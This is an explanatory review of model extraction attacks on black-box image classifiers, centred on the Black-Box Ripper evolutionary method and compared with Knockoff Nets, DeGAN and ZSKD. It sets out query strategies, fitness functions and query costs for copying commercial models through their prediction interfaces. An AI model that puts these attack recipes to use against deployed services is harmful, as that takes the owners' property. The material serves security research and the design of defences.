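# Copying black-box classifiers with generative evolutionary algorithms: model extraction attacks and their defences

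## What it means to copy a classifier through its interface

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can use it but cannot look inside it. Companies often offer models through a programming interface (an API). A customer sends a photograph or a row of figures and receives a prediction, while the model's parameters, design and training data stay with the company. Each prediction reveals a little about the model, and an attacker who collects enough of them can train a second model to behave much like the original.

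A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Most of the classifiers discussed here are neural networks that classify images. The hidden classifier is called the victim model, though some papers call it the teacher, target or oracle. The copy is called the substitute model, or the student, surrogate or knockoff. A query is one input that the attacker sends and the victim answers, and the query budget is the number of queries the attacker can afford, or can send before the owner steps in. The main difficulty is choosing the inputs, because the attacker rarely has the images the victim was trained on. Attacks based on generative evolutionary algorithms generate artificial images and improve them by trial and error, using the victim's answers as a guide.

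### What the victim returns and what the attacker knows

A neural classifier computes one raw score for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits $a_1, \dots, a_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{a_i} / \sum_j e^{a_j}$. If a classifier with the classes cat, dog and fox computes logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for a photograph, the exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1.1, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. An interface that returns all three probabilities gives a soft label, and one that returns only "cat" gives a hard label. A second photograph might have the probabilities 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Its hard label is also "cat", but its soft label shows that it lies close to the decision boundary, the set of inputs for which two or more classes tie for the highest probability.

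Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, list interfaces that return progressively more information: the top label alone, the top label with its score, the scores of the k most probable classes, all the scores, or the raw logits. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that commercial services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision probabilities along with the class. They also built attacks that use only the class label, which worked but needed up to 100 times as many queries against neural networks and multiclass regressions.

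Papers differ just as much in what they assume the attacker knows beforehand. The attacker may know the victim's architecture (the number and kind of its layers), may know which public model the owner started from, or may hold data that resemble the training data. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) assume almost none of this. Their attacker doesn't know the architecture, the training images or what the classes mean, and receives only K unnamed numbers for each picture. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes this attacker as weaker than those of earlier work, but also lists what the attacker does have: a complete probability vector for every query, unrestricted computing power and a publicly available pre-trained network from which to start the copy. Two attacks called "black box" may therefore rest on quite different assumptions.

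### Query, record, train

The attacker chooses inputs $x_1, \dots, x_B$, where B is the query budget, sends them to the victim and records the answers $y_1, \dots, y_B$. The attacker then picks an architecture for the substitute and trains it on the recorded pairs so that its outputs $\hat{y}$ come close to the victim's. This usually means minimising the cross-entropy $-\sum_k y_k \log \hat{y}_k$, where k indexes the classes, summed over all the pairs. For the photograph above, a substitute that outputs 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 has a loss of about 0.99. The minimum loss is about 0.85, reached when the substitute outputs match the victim's 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Some attacks go through this cycle once, while others use the answers so far to choose the next inputs.

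Training one network on another's outputs is older than the attack. Owners do it to their own models to get a small, fast network from a large, slow one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named this knowledge distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) describes the aim as moving knowledge from a "cumbersome" model into a "convenient" one, and traces related work on model compression back to 2006. The owner has the original training images, their true labels and the large model's logits. The owner typically divides the logits by a temperature τ before applying the softmax, which flattens the probabilities and makes the less likely classes more visible. With τ = 2, the cat photograph's soft label becomes 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19.

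Orekondy and colleagues treat distillation as the special case of their problem in which the attacker knows everything. They point out that an attacker lacks the true labels and the logits. If the interface returns the full probabilities at good precision, the attacker does not need the logits, because raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the same flattened label as the logits would. Jagielski and colleagues train their copies on labels of this form. The attacker still cannot compute the original set of images from the answers.

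### An exact solution, and where it stops working

For some simple models the attacker can skip the training and solve for the victim's parameters directly. The plainest case in Tramèr and colleagues is logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes. The input x is a list of d numbers. The model has d weights w and a bias β, and its probability for one of the classes is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}.$$

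Anyone who knows p can undo this function by taking the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$. The left side is known and the right side is linear in the d + 1 unknowns, so each query yields one linear equation. Solving for the unknowns takes d + 1 linearly independent equations.

Suppose d = 2 and the hidden values are w = (2, −1) and β = 0.5. The attacker sends (0, 0) and gets 0.622, whose log-odds are 0.5, which is the bias. The input (1, 0) returns 0.924, with log-odds of 2.5, so the first weight is 2. The input (0, 1) returns 0.378, with log-odds of −0.5, so the second weight is −1, and the attacker now has all three parameters. If the attacker had sent (2, 0) instead of (0, 1), the answer would only have confirmed the first weight and left the second unknown. Hard labels would have been much less useful, because each one shows only whether w · x + β is above or below zero.

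Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on logistic regressions for a range of public data sets. The copies predicted the same class as the victims on every test input and on every input drawn at random from the whole input space, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The number of queries it needs depends on the number of weights, not on the size of the training set.

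With a neural network, the equations are no longer linear. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a small network with one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 unknown parameters. They had to search for a solution by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps and can settle on values that fit the answers well but are wrong. With 2,225 queries, the copy agreed with the victim on 98.7% of test inputs, and with five times as many it agreed on 99.96%. The copy was still approximate, whereas the attack on logistic regression gave an exact solution. The attacker also had to know the network's architecture, a condition that *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model extraction attacks, lists for equation-solving attacks in general.

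As Jagielski and colleagues explain, a neural network's outputs don't uniquely determine its weights. In a network of ReLU units (which pass on positive inputs and output zero for the rest), doubling all the weights into a unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged, and so does reordering the units. An attacker can therefore at best recover one of many networks that compute the same function. Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer. Such a network is piecewise linear, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off, and they compared the slopes on both sides of each kink to work out the unit's incoming weights up to scale. Their copy of a 50,000-parameter digit classifier agreed with the victim on all 10,000 test images. The attack took about 600,000 queries and required the interface to return raw logits as 64-bit numbers. Deeper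 networks are harder to extract, they explain, because one cannot easily tell which layer a kink comes from, the attacker controls the inputs of later units only indirectly, and small numerical errors grow from layer to layer.

In the worst case, a network can output zero except on a tiny fraction of its inputs, so an attacker learns almost nothing until a query lands in that fraction. With 8-bit pixels and only ten relevant inputs, the attacker would have to search 256¹⁰ combinations, more than 10²⁴. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) cites a proof that the learnability of networks with random weights falls exponentially with depth, at least for a broad class of learning algorithms. Nobody deploys either kind of network, so these results are of little use for predicting how well an attacker can imitate a trained image classifier. But they do explain why most attacks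 on deep networks aim for similar behaviour instead of trying to recover the parameters.

### Accuracy, agreement and transfer

Jagielski and colleagues argue that earlier work conflated two definitions of similar behaviour. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the substitute classifies correctly. Agreement, which they call fidelity, is the share of test inputs on which the substitute and the victim give the same class, whether or not that class is correct.

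A copy can have the same accuracy as the victim without making the same predictions. Suppose the victim classifies ten test images and misclassifies only images 9 and 10. Copy A makes the same two mistakes, with the same wrong classes. Copy B gets images 9 and 10 right but misclassifies images 1 and 2.

| | Errors | Accuracy | Agreement with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 9, 10 | 80% | – |
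| Copy A | 9, 10 | 80% | 100% |
| Copy B | 1, 2 | 80% | 60% |

Either copy should serve equally well as a free classifier, but for studying the victim's weaknesses, copy A is a faithful stand-in and copy B is a poor one. When two accurate models are reported to agree often, the agreement is partly a result of their accuracy. Two models that are each right on 80% of the inputs must agree on at least 60% of them, and two that are each right on 90% must agree on at least 80%.

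Agreement also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier for Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes) in a setting that strongly favoured the attacker, who knew the exact details of the training set-up. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of ordinary test images but only 60.2% of images made of uniformly random pixels. Training with the victim's own random seeds raised these figures only to 93.7% and 65.7%, because the graphics hardware introduces small random differences. Base accuracy was about 90%, so even the higher test figure leaves considerable disagreement where the classifier is unsure. This one experiment cannot establish whether the same ceiling holds for other data and larger networks.

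The transfer rate measures how useful a substitute is to an attacker who wants to deceive the victim. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate alteration that makes a classifier err. The attacker can compute such examples on the substitute and then try them on the victim, and the transfer rate is the share that also fool the victim. Jagielski and colleagues do not list it among the goals of extraction, but treat it as something that high agreement should bring about. They measured a rate of 100% for their directly recovered one-hidden-layer networks. Those copies were almost identical to their victims, so the figure doesn't show what a copy trained on recorded answers would achieve.

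### Real photographs as queries

How good a trained copy becomes depends heavily on the images the attacker sends. The attack is easiest when the attacker has the victim's own training images, even without their labels. Jagielski and colleagues tested this case on a victim trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) that classified 95.75% of test images correctly. After 250 queries, a copy trained only on the 250 images the victim had labelled reached 53% accuracy. A training method that also learned from the unlabelled images raised this to 88%.

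Most attackers will have only proxy data, which differ from the victim's training data. Knockoff Nets is the standard attack for this situation. In its simplest form, the attacker sends the victim random photographs from a large public collection and trains a substitute on the soft labels that come back, even when a photograph fits none of the victim's classes. A classifier of bird species, for example, will assign probabilities to sparrows and warblers for a picture of a sofa. Orekondy and colleagues tested this on four victims, which recognised general objects, bird species, indoor scenes and stages of a diabetic eye disease. The photographs came from ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images in a thousand classes, or from OpenImages, a similar collection. After 60,000 random queries, the copies had between 81% and 96% of their victims' accuracy. The copy of the bird classifier reached 89%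 of its victim's accuracy with ImageNet photographs, although only 1% of the victim's 200 species appear among ImageNet's classes.

Presumably this works because a soft label for an irrelevant picture still reflects which shapes and textures the victim associates with each class. But two features of the set-up make the result look stronger than it is. First, victim and substitute both started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet and, in the main experiments, shared an architecture, so the substitute already had many of the victim's visual features before the first query. Later tests with mixed architectures also went well. Second, relative accuracy overstates success when there are few classes. The eye-disease victim was right 58.1% of the time and its ImageNet copy 47.7%, a relative accuracy of 82%. But guessing among the five classes would give about 20%, and the copy recovered just under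 three quarters of the victim's accuracy above that level.

Orekondy and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker that learns which photographs to send. A program groups the collection by subject and draws more often from subjects whose pictures have received high rewards. The reward is higher when the victim classifies a picture with confidence, when the victim's answers are varied, and when the substitute's answer still differs from the victim's. When the collection included the victim's own training images, the adaptive attacker needed 10,000 queries to copy the bird classifier as well as the random one did with 60,000. With unrelated photographs, it usually needed only slightly fewer queries than the random one.

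The method's weak point is its need for suitable photographs. In *Black-Box Ripper*, Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues (2020) found that the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 74.5% to 36.4% as they cut the proxy photographs from 90 classes to 6. The interface can also limit which photographs are useful. Orekondy and colleagues attacked a commercial service for facial features that returned its probabilities per face, so a picture without a face wasted a query, and they had to collect face photographs first. For X-rays or industrial parts, a suitable collection may not exist. An attacker without one can use artificial images, which can also be altered in response to the victim's answers.

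### Generated images and evolutionary search

A generator is a network that turns a vector of numbers, the latent vector, into an image. It can be trained, for example, in a generative adversarial network (GAN), alongside a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones, or in a variational autoencoder, which learns to rebuild images from compressed codes. Once it is trained, the attacker can pick latent vectors at random to produce as many new images as needed, all broadly resembling the training images. A small change to the vector usually makes a small change to the image. Papers call extraction data-free when the attacker uses only generated inputs, without real data from the victim's domain. The term is slightly misleading, since the generator itself may have learned from proxy photographs, as in Black-Box Ripper.

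The generator also makes searching practical. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and nearly all combinations of them look like static. The latent vector is usually much shorter, and almost any setting of it produces something picture-like. The attacker can therefore search for latent vectors whose images get a particular kind of answer from the victim. A gradient would give the direction in which to change the vector for the fastest improvement. The attacker can't compute it exactly through an interface, because the calculation runs backwards through the victim's layers and requires their parameters.

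Evolutionary search needs no gradients. It keeps a population of candidates, here latent vectors, and gives each a score called its fitness. Suppose the population has six vectors, and the attacker wants images that a classifier of cats, dogs and foxes will label as foxes. The generator turns the vectors into six images, and the attacker submits them to the victim in six queries. The fitness of each vector is the probability the victim assigns to "fox": 0.05, 0.31, 0.12, 0.44, 0.08 and 0.20. Selection keeps the best two, with 0.44 and 0.31, as the elite. These stay unchanged, so the best score can never fall. Copies of the elite replace the other four vectors, and the program mutates each copy by adding a little random noise to its numbers. Four more queries score the mutated copies, and the cycle repeats. Most mutations make an image worse, and the next selection removes them.

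The search may not find the best possible image, and it uses many queries. Ten rounds of this toy version take 46 queries to produce one picture for the training set, while Knockoff Nets gets one training pair from every query. But the attacker can reward whatever seems useful, since the fitness can be any score computed from the victim's answer. Security researchers had used evolutionary search on classifiers before anyone copied models with it. *GenAttack* (2018) used a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, to create adversarial examples against image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It needed far fewer queries than earlier black-box attacks.

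## Black-Box Ripper, which evolves images until the model is confident

Knockoff Nets trains the substitute on whatever photographs the attacker can collect. Black-Box Ripper, which Bărbălău and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, uses the collected photographs only to train a generator. It then searches the generator's images for ones that the victim assigns to a chosen class with high confidence, and trains the substitute on those.

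The attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, weights or training images, and the proxy data contain none of the victim's classes. But the attacker does see the probability of every class. If the interface returned only the predicted label, every image that missed the chosen class would get the same score, so the search couldn't tell which images were closer to it. The attacker can also send as many queries as the attack needs. Bărbălău and colleagues aimed only for accuracy and left reducing the number of queries to future work.

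### The three steps

The attacker first trains a generator on the proxy data or downloads a pretrained one. Bărbălău and colleagues tried both GANs and a variational autoencoder (VAE), and got better copies with GANs. The generator then stays fixed. Its images resemble the proxy data, so most of them belong to none of the victim's classes, and the victim tends to divide its probability among several. The evolutionary search looks for images that the victim confidently assigns to a single class.

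For each training image, the program picks one of the victim's n classes at random. The target y is a list with a 1 for that class and a 0 for every other. The generator G turns a latent vector v into an image, and the victim T answers with the probabilities ŷ = T(G(v)). The fitness of v is the squared error between the answer and the target:

$$V(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2.$$

V is 0 if the victim puts all its probability on the chosen class and 2 if it is certain of some other class, so a lower value is better. The search then runs as follows, with the same settings in all the experiments:

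1. Draw 30 latent vectors, with every coordinate uniformly random between −3 and 3. Generate their images and send them to the victim.
2. Stop if the best V is below 0.02.
3. Keep the ten vectors with the lowest V as the elite.
4. Draw 20 copies at random from the elite and add noise to every coordinate of each copy. The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
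5. Send the 20 new images to the victim and return to point 2, for at most ten generations.

This is a very simple form of evolutionary search. It never combines two vectors, and the size of the mutations is fixed. The mutations are also large. The starting coordinates have a standard deviation of about 1.73, and the typical mutation is more than half that.

The search can only make progress if similar vectors give similar images. Real photographs often fall into separate clusters, with no natural images between them. A GAN trained on these photographs tends to fill the gaps with odd in-between images. This is normally a flaw, but Bărbălău and colleagues use it to give the search a continuous path.

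In the last step, the attacker trains the substitute on the evolved images by minimising the cross-entropy between its probabilities and the victim's. Each image is labelled with the victim's probabilities for it, so an image evolved towards "ship" might be labelled 90% ship and 6% aeroplane. Only the final image of each search enters the training set. The substitute trains for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) in batches of 64 images.

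### One search in numbers

Suppose the victim is a CIFAR-10 classifier and the program has picked "ship". The table follows the best image of each generation in an invented but typical search. The second-to-last column gives the probability of each of the eight classes other than ship and aeroplane.

| Generation | Queries so far | Ship | Aeroplane | Each other class | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
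| Start | 30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.0375 | 0.461 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.0125 | 0.131 |
| 2 | 70 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.00625 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

For the starting image, V is 0.60² + 0.30² + 8 × 0.0375², or 0.461. After the third generation V is below 0.02 and the search stops. The attacker has sent 90 queries and gained one training image.

How confident the victim has to be depends slightly on where the remaining probability goes. If the victim gives the chosen class the probability p and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, then

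$$V = (1-p)^2 + 9\left(\frac{1-p}{9}\right)^2 = \frac{10}{9}(1-p)^2,$$

which falls below 0.02 once p exceeds about 0.87. If the rest all goes to a single rival class, V is 2(1 − p)² and p has to exceed 0.90.

These figures assume that the program computes V as a sum, as in the paper's formula, but the text calls V the *mean* squared error. A mean over ten classes would be a tenth as large, so the search could stop at a probability of only about 0.58, and the substitute would then train on much less confident answers. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the code.

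### The cost in queries

Bărbălău and colleagues report no query counts, but an upper limit can be calculated from their settings. The first population takes 30 queries. Each generation adds 20 more for its new images, since the ten elite vectors already have scores. A search that runs for all ten generations takes 30 + 10 × 20 = 230 queries. A program that rescored the whole population each generation would take 30 + 10 × 30 = 330. A batch of 64 training images therefore takes up to 14,720 queries with stored scores and up to 21,120 without.

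Many searches will end sooner, and a search whose first population already contains a good image needs only 30 queries. In *Rebuttal for 3893*, their reply to the conference reviewers, Bărbălău and colleagues state that the images typically converge within ten generations. They don't give an average, so the actual number of queries is somewhere between the two limits.

Knockoff Nets copied its victims with 60,000 queries, which gave it 60,000 training pairs. The same number of queries would give Black-Box Ripper between 260 and 2,000 images. Generating 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, would take it between 1.5 and 11.5 million queries with stored scores. Query counts this high are not unusual for attacks that generate their own images. *Efficient Model Extraction* (2024), which introduced a later evolutionary attack that beat Black-Box Ripper, reports that existing techniques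 can need over 10 million queries even for a Fashion-MNIST classifier.

In a full search, the victim labels 230 images, but the attacker trains on only one of them. An attacker short of queries would have good reason to try training on the other 229 too, since they also have soft labels and many lie closer to the decision boundary than the final image does. They would be less varied than 229 independent images, because most descend from a few elite vectors.

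### Two methods that use the victim's weights

Bărbălău and colleagues compare their copies with those made by Knockoff Nets and by two methods of distillation without the original training data. The two distillation methods are white-box, so they need the victim's weights to compute gradients through it.

*Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks* (Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues, 2019) introduces ZSKD, a method that uses no photographs. ZSKD starts from an image of random noise and adjusts its pixels by gradient descent until the victim's output matches a target. The targets are random lists of probabilities that reflect how similar the classes are in the victim. The victim's last layer has one list of weights per class, and ZSKD measures the similarity of two classes by the cosine of the angle between their lists. A target for "dog" can then give "cat" a sizeable probability and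 "aeroplane" a small one. The images look little like photographs, although some show recognisable outlines of birds or cars. Trained on 40,000 of these images, a copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 69.6% accuracy.

Nayak and colleagues also tried images optimised to put all the probability on one class. On all three of their data sets, substitutes trained on these images were clearly worse than those trained on images with softer targets. This suggests a weakness in Black-Box Ripper, whose fitness also rewards putting all the probability on one class. In the ship example, the label has only 0.10 of the probability left for the other nine classes, so it shows little about how ships resemble them. The finding may not apply to Black-Box Ripper, because its images come from a generator and vary in ways that optimised noise may not. Bărbălău and colleagues didn't try softer targets.

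Addepalli, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *DeGAN*, start from proxy photographs, as Black-Box Ripper does, but let the victim take part in training the generator. DeGAN adds the victim, with frozen weights, as a third network beside the two that make up an ordinary GAN. The generator minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_e H_{\text{image}} - \lambda_d H_{\text{batch}},$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is small when the images pass for proxy photographs, and the constants $\lambda_e$ and $\lambda_d$ weight the other two terms. $H_{\text{image}}$ is the average entropy of the victim's answers to single images, and is low when each answer is confident. $H_{\text{batch}}$ is the entropy of the average answer over a batch, and is high when the batch covers all the classes evenly. If a two-class victim answers (1, 0) to one image and (0, 1) to another, each answer has zero entropy, while their average,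 (0.5, 0.5), has the highest entropy possible. That is the ideal batch. If both answers were (1, 0), the average would have no entropy either, and the generator would have to change.

Black-Box Ripper pursues the same two aims without gradients. Its fitness function rewards confident predictions, and choosing a random target class for each search balances the classes. Black-Box Ripper has to repeat the search for every image, whereas DeGAN's generator, once trained, produces suitable images directly.

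### Results on CIFAR-10

The first experiments copy an AlexNet, an older convolutional network, that classifies 82.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The substitute is a half-sized version of the same network. The proxy photographs come from CIFAR-100, which has equally small pictures in a hundred classes, and Addepalli and colleagues describe how they selected them. The set with 90 classes leaves out only vehicles. The set with 40 leaves out everything even remotely related to CIFAR-10 and keeps classes such as flowers, furniture, trees and buildings. The set with 10 is a random draw from those 40. The set with 6 contains only roads, clouds, forests, mountains, plains and seas, so the generator's training images show no distinct objects.

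| Method | 90 classes | 40 classes | 10 classes | 6 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | 74.5% | 65.7% | 46.6% | 36.4% |
| ZSKD (white-box, no photographs) | 69.5% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| DeGAN (white-box) | 80.5% | 76.3% | 72.6% | 59.5% |
| Black-Box Ripper | 79.0% | 76.5% | 77.9% | 69.9% |

With 90 classes, Black-Box Ripper is 4.5 points ahead of Knockoff Nets and slightly behind DeGAN. With 6 classes, it is 33.5 points ahead of Knockoff Nets and 10.4 ahead of DeGAN. It beats DeGAN, which has full access to the victim's weights, in three of the four cases, though by only 0.2 points with 40 classes. With 6 classes, it is only 0.4 points ahead of ZSKD, so using landscape photographs without the weights worked little better than using the weights without any photographs.

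Bărbălău and colleagues conclude that the search becomes more valuable as the proxy data become poorer. The table alone can't establish this, because the number of photographs and the generator change along with the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training photographs per class, so the largest proxy set contains 45,000 and the smallest only 3,000. Knockoff Nets is limited to those, while a generator can produce new images indefinitely. Bărbălău and colleagues used a Spectral Normalization GAN (SNGAN) for the two larger sets and a Progressively Growing GAN (ProGAN) for the two smaller ones. The switch may explain why the copy made with ten classes is more accurate than the one made with 40.

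The Black-Box Ripper experiments on CIFAR-10 didn't include the generator without the search. The nearest substitute is in the DeGAN paper, where Addepalli and colleagues trained copies on images from a plain GAN that made no use of the victim. This was 8 points worse than training on the proxy photographs themselves when the proxy data had 90 classes, but 18 points better on average with ten classes and 3 points better with six. Letting the victim guide the generator added another 20 points with six classes. This supports the view that when the proxy data contain no objects, most of the benefit comes from using the victim's answers to steer the images. But with ten classes, a good part of Black-Box Ripper's 31-point lead over Knockoff Nets probably comes from having a generator at all.

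The baseline figures for Knockoff Nets with 90, 40 and 6 classes probably come from Addepalli and colleagues, whose published results for training directly on the proxy photographs match them to within a tenth of a point. If so, the copies were made from a slightly different victim, with an accuracy of 83.0%, and without the adaptive choice of photographs that Orekondy and colleagues had proposed. Omitting the adaptive choice is unlikely to change the ranking, because it saved few queries when the photographs were unrelated.

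Over five runs with ten classes, Black-Box Ripper's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, compared with 3.3 for DeGAN. Bărbălău and colleagues take this as evidence that their method is more stable. But Addepalli and colleagues drew a new set of ten classes for each DeGAN run, and their results ranged from 67.0% to 76.6%, so much of the spread may come from the choice of classes. Bărbălău and colleagues don't state whether they also redrew the classes. If they used one set throughout, the two standard deviations aren't comparable, because only DeGAN's includes variation from the choice of classes.

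A later attack gives some idea of how much the soft labels and the search contribute. In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) copied an AlexNet of the same accuracy using only hard labels and about 8 million queries. Their copies reached 76.0% with 40 proxy classes, almost the same as Black-Box Ripper, and 71.4% with ten classes, 6.5 points lower than Black-Box Ripper. So when the proxy data are reasonably varied, an attacker can do about as well with much less information per query.

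All these figures are accuracies. The attack's stated goal is to reproduce the victim's probabilities on test images, but Bărbălău and colleagues measured neither agreement between the two models nor the transfer rate of adversarial examples. A victim with 82.5% accuracy and a copy with 77.9% could agree on anywhere from 60.4% to 95.4% of the test images, and the experiments don't narrow that range. At the lower end, the copy would be a poor substitute for the victim in studying the victim's errors.

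### What the generator adds and what evolution adds

On two other data sets, Bărbălău and colleagues did run the attack without the search, training the substitute on images generated from random latent vectors. One is Fashion-MNIST, with CIFAR-10 photographs as proxy data. The other is 10 Monkey Species, a set of larger photographs of monkeys in their natural habitat. For the monkeys they used two ready-made generators, one trained on celebrity portraits (CelebA-HQ) and one on 143 kinds of cats and dogs from ImageNet.

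| Victim and generator | Victim | Knockoff Nets | Generator alone | With evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG-16, SNGAN | 94.2% | 82.9% | 87.6% | 90.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG-16, VAE | 94.2% | 82.9% | 78.3% | 86.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet, SNGAN | 89.9% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet, VAE | 89.9% | 77.8% | 73.1% | 78.8% |
| Monkeys, portraits | 77.4% | 54.7% | 57.3% | 69.4% |
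| Monkeys, cats and dogs | 77.4% | – | 65.0% | 71.6% |

Evolution improved the copy in all six comparisons. For the large VGG-16 network with the SNGAN, the generator raised accuracy by 4.7 points over Knockoff Nets and evolution added another 2.4, so the generator contributed about two thirds of the gain. For the monkey classifier with a generator of human portraits, the generator contributed only 2.6 points and evolution 12.1. A generator of human faces seldom produces images that a monkey classifier classifies with confidence, so evolution has to change them more.

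The VAE produces blurry images, and without the search, copies trained on them were worse than copies trained on the original photographs. With the search they were better, but still 3 to 4 points below the SNGAN's. For the smaller LeNet victim, with a half-sized substitute, the white-box methods reached 79.6% (ZSKD) and 83.7% (DeGAN). Black-Box Ripper fell between them with the SNGAN and below both with the VAE. With every generator, the search removed part of the remaining gap between the copy and the victim, from 22% of it (LeNet with the SNGAN) to 60% (monkeys with portraits).

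These are single runs, so a difference of about 2 points is weak evidence on its own. But all six comparisons point the same way, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Another limitation is that Bărbălău and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture, yet in every experiment the substitute uses either that same architecture or a half-sized version of it.

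A more serious weakness is that the comparison does not equalise the number of queries. Each training image takes one query without the search and between 30 and 230 with it. For the same number of queries, the attacker could have trained the generator-only copy on up to 230 times as many images. If that copy had already stopped improving, the extra images would have added little. Bărbălău and colleagues let the Knockoff Nets copies train until they converged, but they do not say that they did the same for the generator-only copies.

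The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of evolution from that of selection. One more row in the table could have tested this, using an attacker who sends 230 random images and keeps the one that the victim most confidently assigns to the chosen class, with no mutation. If one random image in a hundred meets the threshold for a given class, 230 images have a 90% chance of including at least one that does, and evolution is hardly necessary. If only one in 10,000 meets it, the chance drops to about 2%, and the attacker needs some way to build on partial successes. Portraits evolved into monkeys are presumably closer to the second case, and SNGAN images evolved into clothing may be closer to the first.

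### Cats and dogs that the victim calls monkeys

Two searches on 10 Monkey Species show what the evolved images look like. One starts from an image of a cat and targets the common squirrel monkey. The final image still shows a cat, now surrounded by leaves and branches, but the victim model classifies it as a squirrel monkey with a probability of 99.37%. The other starts from an image of a dog and targets the bald uakari, a monkey with orange fur and a bare red face. In the final image, the dog's snout has turned into a red stain where the monkey's face would be. The picture doesn't really resemble a monkey, but the victim model classifies it as a bald uakari with a probability of 99.98%.

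Bărbălău and colleagues explain this with earlier research by Geirhos and colleagues, who found that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture. The network may classify an image as a monkey because it contains orange fur next to a red patch, even without the shape a person would look for. The generator can't draw monkeys, because its training data contained none, but it can combine colours and textures from cat and dog photographs into an image that triggers the same response. Such an image can still be useful for training. If the victim distinguishes its classes by texture, a substitute that learns the same textures will often classify real monkeys the same way.

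This explanation fits the uakari better than the squirrel monkey. Many of the squirrel monkey photographs show the animal on a branch, and the evolved image reproduces the branches, so the victim seems to have relied on the background rather than the animal's texture. A broader explanation that fits both images is that the victim uses whatever features happened to distinguish the ten species in its training photographs, and the search finds the ones that the generator can reproduce.

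Bărbălău and colleagues chose the squirrel monkey search as an example, so the images don't show how common such results are. They also didn't test their explanation, for instance by attacking a victim trained to rely on shape. They suggest that owners could impede model stealing by designing networks that rely on semantics (what an image depicts) instead of textures. This defence might work less well if the network relied on coarse shapes, because a search through cats and dogs could still find something with the outline of a monkey.

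### The reviewers' objections

Four NeurIPS reviewers assessed the paper by Bărbălău and colleagues. They generally found the idea intuitive, but two doubted how new it was, since Knockoff Nets had already copied black-box models and evolutionary algorithms were widely used. Their more substantial objections were about the variety of the images, the design of the search and the scale of the experiments.

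One reviewer pointed out that the fitness function doesn't reward diversity. Each search looks for one image that the black-box model classifies confidently, so many searches for the same class might end in the same region of the latent space. Since deep classifiers are often overconfident, that region might also be misleading. The substitute would then train on many versions of a few images and learn little about the rest of the class.

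*Rebuttal for 3893* compares 1,000 random images from the generator with 1,000 evolved ones. The average standard deviation of the pixel values was 0.26 for the random images and 0.27 for the evolved ones, which the rebuttal presents as proof that the search doesn't collapse. The figures rule out the crudest failure, in which every search returns the same picture. But variation in pixels is a weak measure of variation in content. If half the images were copies of one black-and-white picture and the other half were copies of its negative, every pixel would have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest possible on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the set would contain only two pictures. Measuring the variety within each class, using a classifier's features, would have answered the reviewer more directly.

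The same reviewer asked about known faults of generators, such as the blurry images VAEs produce. The authors replied that image quality was irrelevant as long as the attack worked. Their own results for the VAE and the SNGAN suggest that it does matter, though the two generators may differ in ways other than sharpness.

Another reviewer questioned the fixed size of the mutations. Evolution strategies commonly adapt it, taking large steps early in the search and small ones near a solution. The authors replied that they had tried CMA-ES, which adjusts both the size and the direction of the mutations, and saw no improvement. They had also run the search for up to 50 generations and found that ten were enough. Their reply gives no figures for either test. The CMA-ES result is plausible because, as the reviewer had already remarked, an adaptive method has little time to learn in at most ten generations.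 The result also suggests that the authors were too optimistic when they claimed elsewhere in the reply that further changes to the evolutionary algorithm could only bring improvements.

This reviewer also objected that the results came from single runs, which is risky for a method with so much randomness. The authors listed five runs for one case and promised five-run averages for all the experiments, but the published paper gives these averages only for CIFAR-10. The authors justified reporting single runs elsewhere by the small spread on CIFAR-10, although the other experiments involve different generators, victims and data.

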